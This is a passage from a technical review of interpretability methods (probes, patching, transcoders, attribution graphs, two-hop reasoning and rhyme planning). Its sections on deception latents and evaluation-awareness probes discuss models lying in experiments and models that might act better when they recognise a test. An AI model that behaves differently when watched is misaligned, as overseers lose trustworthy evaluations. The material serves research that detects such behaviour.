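The insertion test also examines only how a latent responds after the model reads a cue, not what leads the model to write one. Suppose a model calculates a total in two ways and gets 41 and 43. To write "Wait", it may have to retrieve both totals and compare them, which takes several steps. Once the word is in the text, a detector can respond to it after a single step. The detector would count as token-driven under the insertion test even though a longer computation had produced the token. To find that computation, researchers have to trace what made the model write the word.

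### Latents and probes for deception

Labels for deception have similar problems. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that most latents labeled as related to deception stayed inactive during lies. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 such latents, but turning them up or down never stopped the model from lying about its role in the party game. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering method works for at least some topics. The deception labels may be wrong, or the model may not depend on any one of these latents to lie.

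DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, finding that the latents' average activity differed depending on whether the model made the trade or refused. They suggest that the latents capture ethical decisions. However, the latents with the largest differences had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents may detect the text of a trade order, which appears only when the model trades.

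Moustafa and colleagues found latents about as useful as raw activity for detecting lies. The main exception they report was a setting with "harm pressure", where latents improved some of the probes for Gemma 2 27B.

### Evaluation awareness

Researchers have also trained probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. The training data usually has benchmark questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of ordinary use, so a probe could learn to detect the format rather than evaluation awareness.

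Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two. She took requests that users had sent to a chatbot and had another language model rewrite them as benchmark questions, for instance with four answer options. She also used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in a conversational format. One probe for Llama 3.1 8B learned from ordinary benchmark questions and chat requests of matched length, and another learned from all four kinds of prompt. At layer 24, they classified the following shares as tests:

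| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, barely changed the output, so the probe was not simply responding to formal language.

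These results are clear evidence that the usual training data can't separate format from purpose. As Devbunova acknowledges, they don't show that the model lacks evaluation awareness. A person might also think a request with four answer options is a test, and might not recognise a single line of dialogue as one.

Training on all four kinds of prompt improved the scores, and Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. This is doubtful, because each kind came from a single source or rewriting process, and the probe may have learned to recognise the source or process instead. Both probes also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use, although those prompts were written to test models.

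The second probe worked about as well at layer 8, the earliest layer tested, as at layer 31. Devbunova counts layers from zero, so the model needs at most nine layers to compute the signal the probe detects, whether that signal represents a prompt's purpose or only its source.

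## Counting the steps in a traced circuit

If a probe can read a signal at some layer, the layers up to that point set only an upper limit on the number of steps that produced it. To count the steps, researchers trace a circuit by finding the parts of the model that affect an output, then the parts that affect those, and so on back to the input.

### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching copies an activation, one of a model's internal vectors, from one run into another and measures how the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in three runs. In the clean run, the model reads the original prompt and the researcher stores all its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads a version that lacks the information of interest. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the first two but swaps in a single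 component's activation from the other. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Putting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version could use three unrelated names. If replacing one attention head's output with its output from the corrupted run lowers the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John", that head carries relevant information about the names.

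This doesn't show how many steps lie between the head and the output, because the head may act directly or through later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to separate the two cases. Path patching changes a head's output only along chosen paths, such as those that reach the final scores without passing through another head. A researcher can repeat this, working backwards from the output, to find a chain of heads in which each uses the previous head's result.

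### Four steps to a name

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task of completing these sentences is called indirect object identification. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

They began with the heads that directly raise the score of the correct name. Three heads in layers 9 and 10, counted from zero, had the largest effect. These "name movers" attend from the last token to a name and copy it. The researchers then looked for heads that determine where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads read from the second "John" and make the name movers avoid that name. Tracing back further led to heads that detect the repetition of "John", some of which are induction heads. The longest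 chain in the circuit is:

| Step | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous-token heads | "went" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| 2 | Induction heads | Second "John" | Use this record to find where "John" occurred before |
| 3 | S-inhibition heads | Last token | Bring in this information and steer attention away from "John" |
| 4 | Name movers | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |

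A parallel route takes three steps because other heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The name movers' layer number is therefore more than twice the number of attention steps.

The heads in step 3 use an intermediate result, the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by changing what the repetition detectors passed on. Altering the position reduced the correct name's lead by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Altering the name but keeping the position reduced it by less than 8% as much.

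If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. In sentences with an extra mention of the correct name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect.

But four may be too low a count. Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLPs, and their path patching treated a route through an MLP as direct. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task, so some may add steps between the heads. The circuit is also incomplete. Alone, it reproduced 87% of the correct name's lead, but removing all the name movers from the full model reduced the lead by only 5% because backup heads took over.

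The task itself may need only one layer. Suppose a head at the last token attends equally to every name in the sentence. Its output then contains one third of Mary's vector and two thirds of John's. If *x* is a name's share, two MLP neurons per name can compute

ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 1/3)

This is 1/3 for Mary, and 0 for John and every name that doesn't occur. A single layer could therefore choose the right name in these sentences if it had enough neurons and its vectors kept the names apart. The required depth would be one step, while the realised depth in GPT-2 small is at least four.

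### Transcoders and replacement models

To trace computation through the MLPs as well, researchers need units that are easier to interpret than neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders for this. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its input *x*, it predicts what the MLP would output for *x*. If *ŷ* is the prediction, training minimises

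loss = ‖MLP(*x*) − *ŷ*‖² + sparsity penalty

This makes the links between latents simpler. With one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, the effect of one latent on the next depends on which neurons the current input activates. A transcoder stands in for those neurons. The link between latents in two layers is then a virtual weight, a fixed product of what one writes and what the other reads. (Between different tokens, it also depends on attention.)

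Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The prediction for layer *n* is

*ŷ*ₙ = *W*₁→ₙ *a*₁ + *W*₂→ₙ *a*₂ + … + *W*ₙ→ₙ *a*ₙ

where *a*₁ lists the strengths of the latents that read at layer 1, and *W*₁→ₙ contains what they write at layer *n*. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 10 million and 30 million latents.

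Replacing all the MLP outputs with these predictions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They add back the difference between each MLP's real and predicted output, and they freeze the attention weights and the factors that rescale vectors between layers at their values in the original run. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original model. These changes guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

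### What an attribution graph contains

An attribution graph maps this local version for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the corrections and the possible outputs. With attention frozen, the contribution of a latent *s* to a later latent *t* is

contribution = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the strength of *s* and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of the link. The contributions to a latent add up to its total input, and the latent is active if this exceeds its threshold. For example, suppose one latent has strength 3 and a link of 0.5, another has strength 2 and a link of −0.2, and a correction contributes 0.3. The total is 1.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4, so a latent with a threshold of 1 is active.

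Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the method with the National Digital Analytics Group, a made-up organisation whose acronym the model can't have memorised. Given the name followed by "(N", the 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, latents for "Analytics" feed latents that promote an answer with A in the right place. These seem to feed latents for "DA" and then for "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics", the "DA" latents became weaker, as expected from the graph.

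A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. For another acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes, the default setting left 55, and stronger pruning left 27. Pruning can remove a weak but necessary step.

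The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing links but no incoming ones. Tracing has to stop there because the graph doesn't show what produced the error. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal.

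Freezing attention removes other steps from the graph, which shows what information moves between tokens but not how the model determines where to move it. Given a text about "Aunt Sally" that ends in "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer and leaves out the step that matches the final "Aunt" with the earlier one. An attribution graph could similarly reduce the whole Mary and John circuit to a link from "Mary" to the output, because steps 1 to 3 only determine where the name movers attend.

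Graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, so they don't show steps where one latent affects the answer by keeping another inactive.

### Average path length

Ameisen and colleagues measure the complexity of a graph by its average path length, the average number of links between the input tokens and the output. They first take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links. If *s*ₖ is the share of the tokens' total influence that runs along paths of *k* links, then

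average path length = 1 × *s*₁ + 2 × *s*₂ + 3 × *s*₃ + …

Suppose half the influence goes directly from tokens to the output, 30% passes through one latent, and 20% passes through three latents in a row. The average path length is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 4) = 1.9 links, although a fifth of the influence depends on a chain of four links.

The paper gives an average path length of 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, which can write only to their own layer. Since a path has one more link than latents, these averages correspond to about 1.3 and 2.7 latents in a row. The paper lists the values beside example graphs for one prompt about capital cities, so they are better evidence of how much the tools differ than of how many steps models usually take.

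A low average is weak evidence for shallow circuits for two other reasons. It covers the whole path to the output, including direct links that contribute to almost any prediction, rather than the steps leading to one chosen latent. A link also counts as one step even if it passes through several attention heads.

Error nodes lower the average path length further, because the average includes only paths that begin at a token. Suppose 20% of the input to every node comes from error nodes. A path of two links then keeps 64% of the influence it would have without errors, but a path of ten links keeps 11%. In one of the paper's comparisons, 39% of the influence on the output came from error nodes with the cross-layer transcoder, and 63% with per-layer transcoders.

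Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether changes to the local replacement model have the same effects as changes to the original model. One layer after a change, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over later layers. Attribution graphs are therefore least reliable for long chains.

### Repeated work and real steps

The cross-layer design is meant to shorten paths. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-link path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents at layer 1. If the model only strengthens the same signal at each layer, the shorter path better describes how many different results the model computes.

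In Anthropic's July 2024 notes, Chris Olah named cross-layer superposition as one of the main obstacles for the field. In cross-layer superposition, several layers compute a feature together, as if they were one large MLP. A dictionary for a single layer then captures only part of the computation, and dictionaries for successive layers learn the same feature repeatedly.

A cross-layer transcoder can also remove interactions that matter. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark latents strengthen each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

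Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that training rewards such omissions. They built a small network by hand to calculate whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*, where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer computes

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

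and its second layer computes

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

If both pairs differ, the first layer's outputs add up to 2 and the answer *i* is 1. Otherwise the outputs add up to at most 1 and the answer is 0. The network takes two steps, and cutting the connection between its layers breaks it.

Both kinds of transcoder, trained on the 16 possible inputs, reproduced the network's activity perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the two steps, but the cross-layer one replaced them with a lookup table. It used no latents in the second layer. Its first layer had eight working latents, including one for each of the four input combinations with a positive answer, and these wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output.

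The sparsity penalty is lower for one latent that writes to several layers than for a separate latent at each layer, because it depends on the combined length of everything a latent writes. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2. Four separate latents that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for large values, which reduces it further for the single latent. Once an early latent is active, letting it do the work of later layers therefore adds little to the penalty.

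The table in this example is small, but such tables grow quickly with the number of input pairs. With ten pairs instead of two, the same two-step design needs 21 neurons, while a table needs 1,024 latents just for the positive cases. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be impractical for more complex computations. The example therefore shows that a cross-layer transcoder can hide a step, but not how often this happens.

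### Objections to the toy example

Several readers questioned the example in comments on the forum where Lange and colleagues posted it. One pointed out that a one-layer circuit can solve the task and asked whether the difference matters. Lange replied that no one-layer account can be faithful, because the network takes two steps, and that the tool is meant to show how the network solves the task.

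Another reader wanted to see an input on which the network and its replacement give different answers, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on new data. Such an input is easy to find for a simple table. Suppose the table detects the case *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1, *d* = −1 with the latent ReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3), and the other three positive cases in the same way. Now let *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = 2 and *d* = −1. In the original network, *g* is 2 and the answer is 1, but all four of the table's latents are 0, so the table gives no positive answer. Lange agreed that such tests would be interesting but did not accept them as a definition of faithfulness, because two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still take different steps.

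The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, latents at the first two layers made nearly all the direct contributions to the output in cross-layer graphs, while in per-layer graphs the contributions were spread about evenly over the layers. This fits their theory, but you would also expect it if the transcoder were merging repeated work as intended. Lange and colleagues favour penalising separately what a latent writes at each layer, but a reader who had trained cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 reported that this made little difference to how active latents were distributed. That informal result is some evidence against the penalty being the main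 cause of the imbalance.

Their best example from a language model is a sentence in the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains latents for lists of present-tense verbs and latents for words about selling. The verb latents were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Steering with them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb latents and seemed to show the model looking up the word from the licence text.

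Someone who saw only the cross-layer graph would conclude that the prediction comes from a shallow circuit, but the steering results suggest that the model also uses a general signal for verb forms. Lange and colleagues say they can't be certain which graph is right. The two transcoders also came from different research groups, so differences in training may partly explain why the graphs disagree.

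Per-layer transcoders can misrepresent a model too. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a toy model that computes absolute values with two neurons, where a transcoder can match the output but use a different mechanism. But per-layer transcoders can't write an answer straight into a later layer, so they are less likely to omit a step between MLPs. Their typical error is to count repeated work as several steps. The true number of steps may lie between the two counts, but it could also be higher than both because both kinds of graph leave out the steps that direct attention.

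Crosscoders have a similar problem. They are sparse dictionaries trained on several layers together to find features that persist or develop across layers, but *fmxcoders* reports that only one or two layers effectively determine the activity of a typical latent in a standard crosscoder. Such latents tend to detect surface patterns such as digits, while those that draw coherently on several layers more often detect concepts such as US states.

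### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Tracing the original neurons avoids errors from a replacement model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". It tests a circuit by setting every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average value. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting those neurons to their averages removed almost all of it. The circuits were about as small as ones made of sparse autoencoder latents.

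Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activity made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Neurons have no reconstruction error, so these circuits need no error nodes. A neuron also can't write into a later layer's MLP output, as a cross-layer latent can. But the steps are still hard to count. Preserving just over 80% of the preference took about 100,000 links between neurons, far too many to read individually. To describe a circuit for a question about state capitals, the researchers picked 23 of 257 neurons by hand and sorted them into groups, so the number of steps in the description depends partly on how they sorted them. The method also holds attention weights fixed when it calculates links, so it misses the same attention steps as an attribution graph.

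Another approach is to train a model to have simple circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. Each part of such a model connects to few others, so researchers can trace a circuit in the model itself rather than in a replacement model. However, the number of steps they count applies only to the sparse model. An ordinary model has many more connections available, so it might do the same task in more or fewer steps.

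### Several circuits for one behaviour

Automatic methods may not find a single circuit whose steps one could count, even for a simple task in an ordinary model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with copying, where a model given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" has to predict "D". They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. To find the circuits, they used an automatic method that removed the links that mattered least. Running it three times for each model and each of five sets of tokens gave 75 circuits.

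The circuits for different sets of tokens had different links, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences seem to come from the search method, which has to choose among redundant routes, rather than from the models copying rare and common words in different ways. Links that appeared only in the circuit for one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all models except the smallest, the links found in most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal activity from one set of tokens could also replace that from another.

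To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in six models that used different components for copying and recall. The copying result applies to links between whole heads and MLPs, so the models might still treat rare tokens differently in finer detail.

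If two circuits reproduce the same behaviour with different links, their longest chains may also differ in length, so a count from one search could depend on which links the method happened to remove. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the links that appear in most runs.

Many studies test a circuit while keeping all the outgoing links of every component in it, including links that the circuit leaves out. In the copying experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected links. A circuit with few steps could pass this test because longer routes between its components still work, so showing that a few steps are enough requires a test that keeps only the selected links.

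## Features that carry an intermediate result

A circuit's steps are easiest to tell apart when one of them produces an intermediate result that isn't stated in the text. Such a result is also the strongest candidate for a feature that represents more than the surface of the text.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is a question about a state capital. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They built an attribution graph for this prompt, grouped latents with related meanings by hand, and found these links:

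- Latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas.
- Latents for the word "capital" activate latents that make the model more likely to name a capital.
- The latents for Texas and for naming a capital activate latents that make "Austin" more likely.

The longest chain runs through groups of latents for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The Dallas latents may only identify the word, so the chain contains two lookups, one from city to state and one from state to capital. The model may take more steps than this, since attribution graphs leave out the steps that determine where the model attends. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

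The researchers then tested these links in the model itself by inhibiting one group of latents at a time, setting each group to a negative multiple of its usual strength. When they inhibited the Dallas latents, the Texas and Austin latents weakened, the latents for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the latents for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

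The most informative test replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California. The California latents came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing the Texas latents in the original prompt and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Some replacements that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

Some of these effects are not independent evidence. The method holds the activity of earlier layers at its changed values, so a change in one latent automatically affects others in those layers as the graph predicts. The method doesn't guarantee a change in the model's answer, so Lindsey and colleagues give that change the most weight.

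The swap is good evidence that the model has a separate signal for the state and uses it. A lookup table that links "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" can't explain why the model answers "Sacramento", because the prompt still contains "Dallas".

### Whether the model infers "Texas"

Getting from "Dallas" to "Texas" takes little reasoning, since the two names often occur together and a table with one entry per city would be enough. On this prompt, the activity of the Texas latents may depend only on the token "Dallas", which would make them surface features here.

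According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an invited commentary on a later study, such lookups seem to happen before the context determines which fact is needed. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", for example, a model retrieves much of its stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago. If the same happens with cities, the Texas latents become active whenever a text mentions Dallas. The inhibition tests fit this account, because suppressing the "capital" latents left the Texas latents largely unchanged. A further test could use a sentence about the mayor of Dallas, which doesn't require identifying the state.

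"Texas" is therefore probably an association that the model retrieves, but a later layer also uses it to select the answer, which makes it an intermediate result. The example shows two lookups in sequence, each of which would be simple by itself.

However, replacing Texas with California in the swap test might insert part of the answer directly. "California" and "Sacramento" also occur together, so the California latents might contain part of the signal for "Sacramento". Ruling this out requires comparing the effects of swapping the intermediate result and swapping the answer, which Anthropic did in 2026 with a different method.

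### Questions whose answers a model can't have memorised

Researchers have also tried to tell from models' answers alone whether the models combine facts. They can make it less likely that a model has memorised the answer by choosing pairs of facts that rarely occur together, such as a celebrity's year of birth and the country that hosted the Olympics that year.

Early experiments on pretrained models found substantial evidence that they take the first hop, from the name in the question to the intermediate result, but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The results varied a lot between types of question.

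*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on synthetic facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. No text contains the combined answer, so a model that gets it right without writing out its reasoning must have combined the facts internally. Without writing out the steps, the models failed when both facts were synthetic, but they could succeed when one was synthetic and the other came from ordinary training. When they could write out the steps, they usually succeeded even with two synthetic facts.

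The successes are clear evidence that models can combine facts within a single forward pass, but the failures show that knowing both facts isn't enough. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that models generalised reliably to new two-hop questions if the second hop stayed within the training distribution, but failed if it didn't, even when they knew each fact separately.

The order of the layers may explain this. Suppose a model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas in layer 10, which is early enough to answer direct questions about Texas. If it works out "Texas" from a longer description only at layer 15, layer 10 has already run. The model would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer, and it may not learn one unless its training includes questions that require it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes avoiding the problem with looped models,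 which run the same layers repeatedly. It is also possible that a model can use an intermediate result only if that result appeared in many different facts during training, as Texas would but a newly invented person would not.

If models take the hops in order, the intermediate result should appear before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested this with Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal vector into another prompt and lets the model put it into words. The table gives the average layer at which each result first became readable, for two-hop questions that the model answered correctly:

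| Model | Token | Intermediate result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | End of the subject | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-J | End of the question | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 | End of the subject | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 | End of the question | 11.8 | 10.1 |

The order in which results become readable depends on the model and the token. At the end of four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, but the first intermediate result only at about layer 19. This is evidence against each hop having its own band of layers. It is weaker evidence against the model computing intermediate results at all, because it might compute one at an earlier token and pass on only what is needed later. The two averages may also cover different questions, since a result isn't necessarily readable every time.

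### How many hops recent models manage

Two measurements from 2026 give very different impressions of what models can do without written reasoning. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow a link in the prompt and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and with no other text in the prompt, nearly every model scored within five percentage points of that. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, scoring about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

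These models almost certainly had enough layers. In theory, three layers are enough for two hops when the links are in the text. The models' poor results therefore suggest that language models learn this ability slowly during general training, not that the ability requires many layers.

*Think Fast* (2026) tested more advanced models and found that the best could reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning. If the prompt contains all the links, the doubling method needs only four layers for six hops, so this result doesn't show that the models run through six steps in sequence. A chain of facts recalled from memory would be better evidence of a long computation, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

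In the same study, 50 repetitions of the question raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a causal reasoning benchmark by about 20 percentage points, from a baseline of 23.7%. Repetition gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but no more layers, so its baseline score can't have been limited by depth alone. However, the same number of repetitions lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by 8.5 points.

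### Planning a rhyme

A model writing a rhyming poem can benefit from working out a word well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that fitted the rhyme and the meaning.

The graph instead traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. Latents active on "it" activated latents for words that rhyme with "it", which activated latents for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the candidate latents activated others that made "rabbit" the likely next word. The candidates also affected earlier words in the line. In the graph for "like", the rabbit latents promoted latents for comparisons, which helped the model write a line that could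 end with an animal.

Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit latents, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also suppressed the latents for both words and activated one for "green" from another poem, which changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

In a broader test on 25 random poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word led the model to end its line with that word in 70% of cases, and it often rewrote the whole line to fit. For example, a line about books stacked to the ceiling became one about shelves of stories, "vibrant and green".

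The 70% figure shows that the model can write towards a word the researchers give it, but it doesn't measure how often the model chooses a word in advance. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, which is a better measure of that. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no latent for the planned word.

The chain from sound to candidate to final word has at least three steps. The candidate latents do more than detect the current token, which is a line break. But calling this "planning" can suggest more computation than it requires. The model could find the candidates in one lookup, as in a rhyming dictionary, and attention could then carry the result to later tokens. The experiments show that the model prepares a word and uses it, but they don't show that it searches through many possible lines.

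*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, reports similar behaviour in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Given a first line that ended in "night", the model would have ended the second with "coming fight". A signal for "fight" was already present at the start of the second line. Replacing it at every token with a signal for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which is the main evidence that the signal did more than make one word more likely.

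Evidence from open models is weaker. The invited reviewer tried to reproduce the poetry result in Qwen 3.6 27B and failed, but thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain this. Neither the successful tests nor the failed one compared models of different sizes from the same family, so they don't show how planning varies with scale.

### How representative the traced examples are

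Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They call their published examples success cases and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The examples show that a mechanism exists in some context, but they don't show that it is common.

The estimate describes how often the tool works, so it doesn't mean a quarter of answers involve intermediate results. A chain such as Dallas, Texas and Austin makes an appealing example, which could lead researchers to overestimate how often models reason this way. But long chains are harder to trace, which could lead researchers to underestimate it. The unexplained three quarters could contain many simple lookups, many long computations, or both.

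### A lens for unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations* reduces this problem by testing whole sets of prompts with the Jacobian lens, which needs no dictionary of latents or attribution graph. The lens looks for directions that would make the model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

It extends the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers, where the model may represent the same thing along different directions. The Jacobian lens first measures how small changes at a layer affect the final layer. For a vector *h* at token *t*, it calculates

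*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *s*) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*)

over 1,000 prompts, all tokens *t* in them, and every token *s* from *t* onwards. The scores for words are then

scores = *U* norm(*J* *h*)

where *U* is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the final vector. Each word gets its own direction at each layer, given by a row of the product *U* *J*. The average over many texts matters because it picks out a general tendency to say "spider", not the effect that the signal happens to have in one sentence.

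On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers test whether the model uses it by swapping the strengths of the directions for two words and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

For example, suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). The vector (3, 0.5, 2) then contains a strong "spider" signal and a weak "ant" signal. Swapping the two signals turns it into (0.5, 3, 2). When the researchers made this swap in the model, at every token and over a range of layers, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

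The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The new answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much stronger evidence than a few selected examples, though the researchers already knew the intermediate result for every question.

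### Whether the swap inserts the answer

The objection to the California swap applies here too, because the direction for "ant" might contain part of the signal for "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should start to work at about the same layers. But swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. This supports the view that the model uses the intermediate result (the animal) before it has the answer (the number).

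Another experiment tested the same swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 trials when the swap was twice as strong. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were most common when the lens had shown only a weak signal for the original word, so the method may have missed the direction the model was using.

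The review considers a subtler alternative, in which a model answers a two-hop question with only one round of lookups. Suppose the signal for "Paris" is roughly the sum of the signals for "French" and "capital city". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could retrieve "French" from "champagne" and "capital city" from the question at the same time, then add them. It would reach "Paris" without using "France" to look up its capital.

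On this account, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well, which isn't what happened in Claude. But in the reviewer's own tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate result, though both had an effect. The reviewer suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose signals are closely related. The evidence for two separate steps is therefore good in the Claude models, but doesn't extend to every model that answers two-hop questions.

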